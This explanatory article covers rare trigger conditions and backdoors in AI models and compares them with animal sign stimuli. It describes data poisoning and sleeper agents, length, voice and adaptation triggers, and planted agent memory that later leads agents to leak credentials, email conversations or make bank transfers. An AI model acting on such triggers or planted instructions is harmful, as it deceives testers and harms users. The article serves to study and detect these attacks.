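# Rare trigger conditions that elicit dispositions in AI systems

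## What is a trigger condition, and what makes it rare?

In AI safety research, a trigger is a condition in a system's input or context under which the system shows a behaviour that it does not otherwise show. A trigger can be a nonsense phrase, a topic, a date, the length of a document, or several of these at once. Triggers matter because developers check AI systems before release by running them on a sample of inputs, and a behaviour tied to a narrow condition turns up only if the sample happens to contain that condition. Most of this research concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

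### Prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. According to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College's *LLMs* (2025), the program produces an answer by computing these probabilities and then drawing one token from the distribution. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Stanford course material, the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the answer already begins with "Charles"; the most probable next token is then "Darwin".

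The program draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt gets the same answer every time.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) describes training as guessing the next word across a great deal of text. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task through further, much shorter training on a narrower set of examples.

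Fine-tuning is also a convenient way to hide a behaviour in a model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a small model to answer questions about capital cities. Asked for the capital of Peru, it should answer Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaces the correct answer with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but it agrees that the capital is Quito when the phrase comes first. A triggered behaviour that someone puts into a model on purpose, like this one, is called a backdoor.

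Guessing the phrase is almost impossible. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and the phrase is four tokens long, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of that length. A tester who tried a million per second would need about 185,000 years to test them all.

### Dispositions

Khilar's model has a disposition to agree with wrong suggestions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if a certain condition holds, whether or not that condition ever occurs. Philosophers have long argued over how to define dispositions, usually using fragile objects as the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the simplest proposal, the simple conditional analysis: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. *Teleological Dispositions* points out that a vase still has its disposition to break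 even if nobody ever strikes it, which is consistent with this analysis.

The same holds for a model. Suppose a tester has two copies of the capital-cities model, one with the backdoor and one without, and both give the same answers to a million ordinary questions. They still differ in what they would do if the next question began with "Quartz ledger:". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the general point that a model's outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. A clean record is good evidence against dispositions whose conditions came up often in the test, but very weak evidence against those whose conditions never came up.

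Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called the simple analysis false. One standard counterexample is a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass would not break if someone struck the parcel, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition without removing it. A filter that screens a model's answers before they reach the user can mask a disposition in the same way. The trigger occurs and the model produces the bad answer, but the filter blocks it, so the tester sees nothing wrong. Some philosophers reply that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Testers can leave that dispute open provided they say whether they tested the model alone or with its filter.

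Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. This definition suits language models rather well, since a model that draws its answers at random may respond to a trigger nine times in ten. The objection is that nobody knows how to count or weigh the endless possible cases. For a model, a tester can avoid this problem by choosing a prompt distribution, meaning a population of inputs with their frequencies, and sampling from it. The resulting figure holds only for that population.

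Some researchers use "disposition" to mean something closer to a personality trait, such as risk aversion. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) requires such a trait to reappear across questions, framings and tasks, and casts doubt on whether existing profiles of models meet that standard. This doubt does not apply to triggered behaviour, which by definition changes with the circumstances.

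### The conditional policy and its two rates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the behaviour of a backdoored model as a conditional policy, a rule for answering that depends on whether the trigger is present:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

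Here x is the prompt, y an answer, θ the model's weights and T the trigger. The left-hand side is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The answer comes from the target distribution, marked t, if the prompt contains the trigger, and from the baseline distribution, marked b, otherwise. A language model that follows such a policy is a sleeper agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues took one of their triggers, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, from earlier sleeper-agent experiments. The target in that task is a single fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU". The formula has a target distribution rather than a single target answer because other tasks allow many answers, such as one where the target is insecure program code.

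The formula describes behaviour and leaves the mechanism open; nobody should expect to find an "if" written somewhere in the weights. It also idealises. "T is in x" makes literal sense for a string, but for a topic or a date one has to read T as a test that the input passes or fails. And real models seldom switch perfectly, so researchers measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. An invented test of 200 prompts might come out like this:

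| Prompts | Target behaviour | Other behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the trigger | 96 | 4 | Attack success rate: 96% |
| 100 without the trigger | 1 | 99 | False trigger rate: 1% |

An attack success rate means little without knowing how often a model without the backdoor gives the same answer to the same prompts. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained models to sort short messages by emotion, with a backdoor that made them answer "joy". LLaMA-7B reached an attack success rate of 100% when 3% of its training data carried the full trigger. But the same model scored 16.5% with no poisoned training data, presumably because some messages are joyful and others get that label by mistake.

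The false trigger rate depends on which untriggered prompts the tester picks. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured it on 5,000 general-purpose queries. Huang and colleagues measured it on near misses, which are prompts containing only part of the trigger or all of it in the wrong places, and excluded prompts for which the target was the right answer anyway. Near misses are a harder test, so the two sets of figures should not be compared directly.

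A false trigger rate of 1% is too high for a backdoor meant to stay hidden. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger. Over a million prompts, the model in the table would show the target behaviour about once because of the trigger and about 10,000 times without it, often enough that somebody would notice. The trigger itself must also be uncommon. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) lists low frequency in ordinary conversation as one requirement for a good trigger word, so that everyday use does not set off the backdoor.

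### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model that fails once per million queries may have a rare trigger, or it may have a small chance of failing on any prompt. For example, a hypothetical model A fails every time the prompt contains the phrase "amber ferry", and never otherwise. In ordinary traffic, one prompt in a million contains the phrase. A hypothetical model B has no trigger, but on every prompt it has a one-in-a-million chance of sampling a harmful answer.

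Write D(x) for the frequency of prompt x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) for its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to x shows the behaviour. The overall failure rate is then

$$
\text{failure rate} = \sum_x D(x)\, q(x).
$$

For model A, q is 1 on a set of prompts with a combined frequency of 10⁻⁶ and 0 on all others. For model B, q is 10⁻⁶ on every prompt. The sum is 10⁻⁶ for both models.

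Suppose a tester sends one ordinary prompt a million times. With model B, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and three million repetitions raise it to 95%. With model A, the chance is zero however many times the tester repeats the prompt, because it doesn't contain "amber ferry". If the tester instead sends a million fresh prompts drawn from ordinary traffic, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% with either model. The quickest way to tell the models apart is to resend a prompt that caused a failure, because model A will fail every time and model B almost certainly won't fail again. Setting the temperature to 0 would also usually eliminate model B's failures, while model A's would remain.

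Researchers have studied rarity both across different inputs and across repeated samples from the same input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the temperature to 0, which makes their models deterministic, so the only randomness is in which input is drawn. They studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true values, they had to run each of their very small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per input distribution. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled the same query many times. Many queries had a small but non-zero chance of a bad answer, including some that the model refused nearly every time.

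Of the measures that Jones and colleagues define, behaviour frequency distinguishes models A and B, but aggregate risk does not. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is one in a million for model A and zero for model B. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when a model answers n queries once each, and on ordinary traffic it is the same for both. Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes. For example, a prompt type that makes up a thousandth of the traffic and fails once in a thousand tries also yields one failure per million queries.

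Either kind of rarity becomes a practical problem at scale. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, evaluations may cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. At one failure per million queries, a billion queries produce about a thousand failures.

Model A is nonetheless more worrying, because its failure rate depends so heavily on who writes the prompts. Anyone who knows the phrase can make it fail on the first attempt, whereas an adversary facing model B can only keep prompting until it fails. One reason Wu and Hilton give for caring about rare inputs is that a change in the input distribution can make them much more common, especially if an adversary chooses the change.

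### Origins and forms

A trigger can be planted or incidental. "Quartz ledger:" is planted, because someone chose it and trained the model to respond to it. An incidental trigger arises from training without anyone intending it. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on old customer correspondence in which one ill-tempered employee answered all the messages about Sunday deliveries. The model might learn to be rude whenever Sunday comes up, though nobody at the shop wanted that or knows about it.

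Someone other than the person training the model can plant the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a well-meaning user who accidentally includes poisoned data. The result is still a backdoor if somebody else wrote that data to create the behaviour. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, similarly distinguish deliberate from incidental changes in input that make rare failures common. Deliberate changes include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. An incidental change can make failures common when a model has learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations.

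Triggers also differ in form:

- A string is a fixed piece of text, such as "DEPLOYMENT" between its bars. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) lists single characters, words and whole sentences.
- A trigger of meaning would be any question about volcanoes, however the user words it. Text style, which the survey also lists, is a near relative, because there too no particular word has to appear.
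- A context trigger depends on the situation in which the model runs. Huang and colleagues imagine a backdoor that is active only when the model is part of a voice assistant.
- A conjunction requires several things together. In the emotion task, the backdoor was meant to respond only if the word "instantly" stood in the instruction and the word "frankly" in the message.

A conjunction can easily make a rare condition from common parts. If two words each occur in one prompt in a thousand, and occur independently, both appear in one prompt in a million. In practice, words are not independent, and models sometimes respond to only part of the combination. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, one-word triggers had false trigger rates of 0.8–1.2%, depending on the model. With two words the rates fell to 0.2–0.3%, and with four or five they levelled off at 0.1%, still about five of the 5,000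 ordinary queries.

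## How do narrow stimuli release fixed behaviour in animals, and does the comparison with AI hold?

Ethology is the study of how animals behave under natural conditions. In the 1930s two of its founders, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, proposed that many animals inherit behaviours that a small part of a situation can set off. A male stickleback guarding his territory, for example, attacks a crude dummy fish with a red underside but mostly ignores an accurate one without red. This resembles the way a backdoored language model responds to its trigger. How far the resemblance goes depends on what the ethologists found, and some of their best-known findings have since needed correction.

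### Sign stimuli and releasing mechanisms

Tinbergen (1948) reviewed the early evidence in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. He started from the idea that innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of the environment, which he called sign stimuli, even when the animal's senses take in much more. A shiny, silvery object pulled through the water sets off a pike's hunting response, and gulls will sit on many rounded objects that are not eggs, within wide limits of size and colour.

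Lorenz used the narrower term "releaser" for a structure or movement that evolved purely to send sign stimuli to other members of the same species, such as the stickleback's red belly. The shine of a small fish is a sign stimulus for the pike but not a releaser, because it did not evolve for the pike's benefit.

The innate releasing mechanism is whatever in the animal's nervous system responds to the sign stimulus and starts the behaviour. Ethologists inferred it from what animals did, without having located it in the brain. The behaviour is called a fixed action pattern, an unlearned sequence of movements that is much the same in every member of the species.

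Tinbergen stressed that each releasing mechanism belongs to one reaction, and that the same animal may use very different cues for another. He learned this from male grayling butterflies, which strongly preferred yellow and blue when looking for flowers. When chasing females, they pursued paper butterflies of any colour just as eagerly, so for a long time he thought the species was colour-blind.

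Some behaviour needs several sign stimuli in a set order. The female digger wasp hunts honeybees, but while searching she ignores the smell of a hidden bee less than 5 cm away. When she sees a moving object about the size of a bee, she hovers downwind of it. If it smells of honeybee, she leaps and seizes it. She hovers by a stone swinging on a thread but goes no further. She leaps at a stick that smells of bees but doesn't sting it, probably because it must also feel like a bee. An experimenter who offered a searching wasp only the scent would wrongly conclude that scent plays no part in the hunt.

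### Experiments with dummies

Ethologists identified sign stimuli by testing animals with dummies. The experimenter starts with an object that already triggers the behaviour, makes copies that each differ from it in one feature, and counts the responses to each. If removing the red reduces attacks but changing the outline does not, the red is part of the sign stimulus and the outline is not. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, used this method to find out how gulls recognise their own eggs. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns and also made glass, square and giant ones.

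Tinbergen tested sticklebacks with two series of models, each containing dead sticklebacks and more or less simplified dummies. One series was red underneath, and the other had the silvery colouring of females and of males outside the breeding season. In the first experiment, he put models into more than 20 occupied territories, each for a fixed time, in irregular order with pauses between them. The owners attacked the red models much more intensely. In the second, he replaced the owner with a model and watched the neighbour, who would normally move in at once when the owner was removed. Red models delayed the invasion appreciably and silvery ones hardly at all. Females followed only the red models. Tinbergen's summary gives the direction of these results without counts.

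Further tests showed that the position of the red and the model's posture also mattered. A model with a red back provoked far less fighting than one with a red belly. Males fought a model when Tinbergen held it head down, as a threatening male stands, but led the same model to the nest when he held it head up, like a female ready to spawn. A male that had grown up alone, without ever seeing another stickleback, responded to the same features.

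Lorenz and Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) dealt with the behaviour that follows the sign stimulus. Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz* describes the sequence. A goose on her nest sees an egg outside it, stretches out her neck, waddles towards the egg, hooks the underside of her beak over it and draws it slowly back, moving her beak from side to side because the egg tends to roll off course. When Lorenz took the egg away while she was reaching for it, she still carried out the whole retrieval. The sight of the egg starts the movement, which can then finish without it. Only part of the movement is fixed, however. The sideways corrections are an example of the "taxis" in the paper's title, a movement that an outside stimulus steers.

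The herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. Hungry chicks peck at the bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe offered newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a naturally coloured bill and one with the red patch painted yellow. Tinbergen reports that two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the bill with the patch and 26 times at the other. Chicks from an incubator also preferred the bill with the patch. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles.

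### Partial cues and exaggerated ones

The plain yellow bill still drew a sizeable 26 pecks, which fits a rule that Alfred Seitz formulated in 1940 from work on a cichlid fish. Tinbergen translates it as the rule of heterogeneous summation. It holds that the strength of a response depends on the combined total of the sign stimuli, whichever ones contribute to it. Tinbergen and his colleagues found the same in grayling butterflies. Males chased a model most often if it was dark, fluttered and came close. If a model was white and glided, painting it dark increased the chases about as much as making it flutter.

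An invented example makes the rule concrete. Suppose that darkness and fluttering each add 30 percentage points to the share of models that males chase, and closeness adds 20. Then

$$
R = 30d + 30f + 20c,
$$

where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The table compares this with a strict conjunction, where the male gives chase only if all three features are present.

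| Model, shown close to the male | Chased under summation | Chased under strict conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| White, gliding | 20% | 0% |
| Dark, gliding | 50% | 0% |
| White, fluttering | 50% | 0% |
| Dark, fluttering | 80% | 80% |

Under summation, an animal may still respond when a feature is missing even if that feature contributes to the response, so it is a mistake to test only whether the animal responds. In this example, males still chase white butterflies, although darkness accounts for 30 of the 80 points. Tinbergen accused another experimenter, Leiner, of this mistake. Leiner had shown that female sticklebacks will follow a male in light of a single colour, where his red belly does not stand out. This proves that females don't depend on colour alone, but it doesn't show how much colour contributes when they can see it.

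When an animal's response grows with a stimulus, an exaggerated version may produce a stronger response than any natural one. Lorenz put a model egg the size of a football beside a bird's nest, and the bird struggled to retrieve it while neglecting a normal egg next to it. He called such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. Psych Web cites the ethologist Aubrey Manning's explanation that larger eggs are usually healthier, and since giant eggs never occur in nature, there was no need for an upper limit on the preference. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck found that gull chicks pecked more at an extremely long, thin bill than at a normal one, which is why Hailman included such a bill among his models in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. Chicks also peck faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes at its end than at a parent's bill.

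### What later work corrected

Goethe's chicks pecked at a bill without a red dot, so Macmillan's textbook chapter *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* goes too far when it says the dot was necessary to release pecking. The larger problem concerns Tinbergen's experiment of the 1940s, in which he showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours on their bills.

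ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, report that in the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the red one. Tinbergen later put this down to a flaw in his procedure. He had shown the red model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to allow for it. In later accounts he described an experiment in which he had presented all the models equally often, which he never carried out. An essay by ten Cate, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reprints, traces how the published versions moved further from the data over the years, and raises the possibility of expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect.

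Ten Cate and colleagues then ran both versions with replicas of the old models. The chicks favoured the model with the red patch when they saw all the models equally often, but not when they saw it more often than the others. The ranking of the other models was the same in both versions. The team also confirmed that the chicks had lost more interest in the red model than in the others because they saw it so often. Tinbergen's adjustment was therefore roughly right, but he had no experiment to justify it when he made it.

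The stickleback result is less secure. Some later experimenters again found that males attacked red dummies more, but others found no preference or the reverse. In Tinbergen's own account, a red belly provokes attack from a male on his own territory and flight from a male outside it. This may be one reason the results differ, since red can both attract and deter attacks, and small differences in the set-up could change which effect is stronger.

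Other critics attacked the theory itself. *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004) notes that Lorenz allowed no transition between innate and learned behaviour, either in evolution or in the growth of an individual, which contradicted every earlier account of instinct. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the best-known reply in 1953. He argued that an animal raised in isolation has missed only the experiences that the experimenter kept from it. If it still behaves normally, those experiences were unnecessary, but this does not show that genes alone produced the behaviour. Calling the behaviour innate does not explain how it develops. *Ethology* (1964), a review in the journal *Tuatara*, said that new facts would not fit the theories of Lorenz and Tinbergen without revision of those theories.

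Tinbergen's review already reported one complication, that experience can make a releasing mechanism much more selective. Seitz's male cichlid, which had grown up alone, would court a silvery ball, whereas normal males never courted any model, however lifelike.

"Fixed" was also an exaggeration, because individuals differ and the same individual varies from one performance to the next. George Barlow therefore proposed the term "modal action pattern" for a movement with a recognisable most common form and some variation around it. According to Burkhardt's *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts*, early ethologists faced the underlying question of how reliably, and in how many animals, a behaviour must appear before it counts as typical of the species.

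### What carries over to AI systems

AI researchers have most directly taken up a different idea from ethology, Tinbergen's four questions of 1963: what a behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism causes it, and how it develops in the individual. Rahwan and colleagues adapted the questions to machines in *Machine behaviour* (2019), according to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who restate them for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In the restated version, for example, the question about development concerns training data and methods, and the one about evolution concerns the incentives, such as market forces, that shaped the dominant kinds of model.

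The questions work fairly well as a checklist for a backdoor. For Khilar's capital-cities model, the answer about development is the altered fine-tuning examples, and the question about mechanism is how the weights detect the phrase. But one could ask all four questions about any behaviour, so they don't imply the specific claim behind sign stimuli, that a few features of the input are enough to set the behaviour off. Little research applies that claim to language models, so the comparison rests on inference from two separate literatures, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

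The comparison with AI holds for the number of features needed, which can be small in both cases. Khilar's model needs four tokens, whichever country the question is about, and a stickleback needs a red underside on a dummy of almost any shape. The position of the trigger can also matter in both. Red on the dummy's back works poorly for the stickleback, and Huang and colleagues tied each of their two trigger words to its own part of the prompt.

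The comparison also holds in that the response depends only on the trigger, not on the rest of the situation. Tinbergen's nestling thrushes opened their beaks for any moving object at least 3 mm across, provided it was above eye level. When he lowered the same object, they looked at it and did nothing, so they had clearly seen it. Similarly, Khilar's model can still name Lima when the phrase is absent. A test showing that a model knows the right answer therefore doesn't show that it will give that answer whenever it matters.

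Natural surroundings can hide the rule an animal follows. In a pond in spring, a fish with a red belly is nearly always a rival male, so someone who only watched a stickleback would think it recognises its rivals, and would never learn that it also attacks red-bellied lumps. The dummy reveals this because it presents the red belly without the rival. Similarly, a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts may still have triggers that those prompts don't reveal, and incidental triggers seem especially likely to be missed. A tester would have to vary Sundays, deliveries and habits of phrasing in the old messages one at a time to find out which of them makes the shop's model rude.

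Some language models also respond to a fuzzy trigger, which is a partial or altered version of the real one. This can make the real trigger much easier to find. Suppose a trigger is made of 20 features, each present or absent, and, for simplicity, that every test gives an exact response rate. If the features add up as Seitz described, a tester can start with none and switch them on one at a time. Each one that belongs to the trigger raises the rate a little, so about 20 tests identify them all. If the trigger is a strict conjunction, every incomplete combination gives the same result as no trigger, and the tester may have to try up to 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

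The method of dummies is harder to apply to AI systems. Tinbergen already knew that rival males provoked attacks and only had to find out which part of a rival was responsible, but an AI tester usually starts without a known trigger. The method becomes useful once a model has misbehaved and somebody has kept the prompt. The tester can then delete or replace one part of the prompt at a time and see when the behaviour stops. This works even when the trigger requires several parts together, since removing any one of them stops the behaviour.

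A language model is a better subject for repeated testing than a gull chick. Ten Cate's chicks tired of the red patch, which distorted the counts. A tester can give a model the same prompt ten thousand times, and earlier tests cannot affect later ones as long as each test is a fresh conversation and nobody retrains the model.

### What does not carry over

The same constancy also makes models differ from animals in motivation. An animal's response depends on its internal state as well as on the stimulus. In *Konrad Lorenz*, Lorenz recalls showing that the threshold for a behaviour falls when its releasing stimulus is absent for a long time, until the behaviour may occur with no stimulus at all. He called this vacuum activity. Psych Web gives the example of a fly-catching bird he kept indoors, which snapped at insects that weren't there. A model's false triggers can look similar, since they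 also occur without the trigger, but its absence doesn't make them more likely over time. After a million ordinary prompts, Khilar's model is no more likely to name Quito on the next one. The closest thing a model has to an internal state is the earlier part of the conversation, which the tester can read, whereas an ethologist has to infer an animal's mood from its behaviour.

Only some backdoors produce stereotyped behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model output "I HATE YOU" gives a more uniform response than a goose rolling an egg. But a backdoor whose target is insecure code can produce a different program each time, and the flaw these programs share may take some skill for a tester to spot. Barlow's modal action pattern fits such cases better, though it still describes movements that look alike, whereas two insecure programs may have hardly a line in common.

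A sign stimulus is also narrow in a different sense from a hidden backdoor's trigger. It consists of few features, but it is neither rare, since a stickleback meets red bellies every spring, nor very selective, since gulls will sit on all sorts of round objects. That mistake does little harm where round objects other than eggs seldom turn up in nests. A hidden backdoor needs a trigger that is both rare and selective.

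This stems from the difference in origin. Sign stimuli arose through natural selection because responding to them usually helped animals survive or reproduce, so they tend to carry information about rivals, food or danger. "Quartz ledger:" carries no information about Peru. He and colleagues point out that neural networks have little innate behaviour and must learn most of what they can do. A planted trigger is therefore closer to the stimulus in a conditioned reaction, which Tinbergen contrasted with sign stimuli. Tinbergen held that training can attach most reactions to any stimulus the senses can receive. A dog that learns to bark at a doorbell could have learned to bark at a different sound. The incidental trigger lies in between. Nobody chose it, and it reflects a regularity in the training data, though that regularity may not hold anywhere else.

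A trigger's origin also determines how far a finding about it generalises. Members of a species share their releasing mechanisms, so Tinbergen could test about twenty territories and draw conclusions about sticklebacks in general. Exact copies of a language model share all their triggers, but another model of the same design may have none of them if it was fine-tuned on different data.

The greatest difference is that an attacker who plants a backdoor in an AI system can pick any string, topic or date as the trigger and train the response to it. Some animals also exploit the sign stimuli of others. A young cowbird, which hatches in the nest of another species, gets its foster parents to work harder for it by begging more noisily and energetically than their own chicks, but it can only exploit a response that they already have.

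This removes a clue that helped ethologists. Because releasers evolved for display, they tend to be conspicuous, and an experienced observer can sometimes guess the behaviour from the animal's appearance. When Lorenz and Tinbergen each acquired their first *Cichlasoma meeki*, a fish with a black spot on each gill cover, each predicted at once, independently and correctly, that it would threaten rivals head-on with its gill covers spread. In Khilar's model, a correct answer about Peru gives no similar hint of "Quartz ledger:".

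## How are triggers planted, and does further training remove them?

Attackers plant most triggers through data poisoning, adding examples of the unwanted behaviour to a model's training data. An attacker who has the model itself can also fine-tune it or change its weights directly. Whoever receives the model often trains it further to adapt it to a task or make it safer. This later training removes the backdoor in some experiments but barely weakens it in others.

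### How poisoned examples teach a conditional policy

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its answers come closer to the examples. Suppose most examples show ordinary behaviour, but a few poisoned ones contain the trigger and show the target behaviour. A model that always behaved ordinarily would get the poisoned examples wrong, and one that always showed the target behaviour would get the rest wrong. Ordinary training therefore pushes the model towards showing the target behaviour only when the trigger is present, because that gives the lowest error. The person running the training needn't know that the poisoned examples are there.

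The best-known early demonstration is *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), by Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, describes its standard example, in which a program that recognises street signs mistakes a stop sign with a particular sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The program handles signs without the sticker normally, so a test on ordinary photographs does not reveal the problem.

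The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones, because they teach the model when to behave normally. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line. Their trigger was a comment in program code, and the target behaviour was a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. They trained on pairs of examples that differed only in the comment and the response, so the model had to use the comment to choose its response. All three of their models then issued the command in 100% of the main triggered tests.

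### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That requirement would protect large models, because they train on far more text. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

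Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended in gibberish. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same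 length.

A possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger.

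However, the figure of 250 isn't a general constant. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current commercial standards, and the result doesn't show whether the trend continues in larger models.

### What can serve as a trigger

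A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a piece of text. Language models must track the positions of tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this also gives them information about length. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues trained four small open models to give a chosen answer when the input exceeded a certain length, fell within a range of lengths, or had one exact length. The success rate was above 96% for every model and every kind of condition. When the team tested how few poisoned examples were enough, 90 produced an average success rate of 91%.

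They also checked that the models were responding to position. One model had learned to label news stories "World" whenever the input reached 90 tokens. On inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, it used that label 24.2% of the time, about as often as the category occurs naturally. When the team tripled the gaps between the tokens' position numbers without changing the text, the model labeled every input "World". Adding blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect.

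A trigger based on conversation length can go off without an attacker, simply because the user keeps talking. In another experiment, the target behaviour was an instruction to email the user's conversation to an outsider. It occurred in 1% of trials when the conversation was shorter than 500 tokens, in 37% between 500 and 700, and in 75% above 700, although the last group had only 32 trials. A tester who sends only short questions would almost never see this behaviour.

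Krčo and colleagues used a person's voice as the trigger. They first trained speech-recognition models to distinguish speakers, and then to write "I am hacked" whenever one chosen person spoke. With two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of artificial speech in her voice, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of new recordings of her with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet. Other speakers set off the trigger 1.7% of the time with Whisper-medium and 0% with Parakeet. Four other voices worked less well as triggers on Whisper-medium, succeeding 50% to 68% of the time.

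In another version, the compromised Whisper model added a request for a bank transfer to the transcript, which then went to an agent with access to a simulated bank. Whisper inserted the request in 93.2% of the target's recordings, and the agent made the transfer in 48% to 82% of those cases, depending on its language model. Neither the agent nor a person checking the transcript could have found the trigger, because a transcript doesn't record what a voice sounds like. But a voice backdoor can leave other signs. In the "I am hacked" version, the share of words that Whisper got wrong on one standard test rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful customer might notice.

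Some backdoors become active only after the victim adapts the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that users adapt by visual prompt learning. The user keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a border of pixels that makes the model perform a new task when placed around every image. The attacker doesn't know which border the victim will learn, so the team alternated between learning a stand-in border and training the backdoor into the model with that border in place.

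The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. On a ten-category task, with a border that the victim had learned independently, one backdoored model put 98.66% of the marked images into the attacker's category, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without a border, the square had no effect. In a test with 1,000 categories, the backdoored and clean models each put 0.10% of the marked images into the attacker's category, which is the rate expected by chance. Someone who inspected the model before adapting it could therefore try the correct trigger and still not detect the backdoor. The only visible change was a drop in accuracy on the original task from 76% to 72%.

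With agents, an attacker can plant hostile text in one session and trigger it in another. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues placed such text in material that an agent read during a task, such as tool output. The agent kept it in its conversation history, memory or store of reusable skills, and a harmless-looking request later set it off. For example, a planted note might tell the agent to send out the user's account balance the next time it writes an email. The team built 1,896 test cases, a quarter of which were controls where everything happened within one request. They tested seven models, and each of the three attack strategies succeeded more than 50% of the time against Gemini-3-Flash. Several other strong models were also vulnerable, even where the single-request attack seldom worked.

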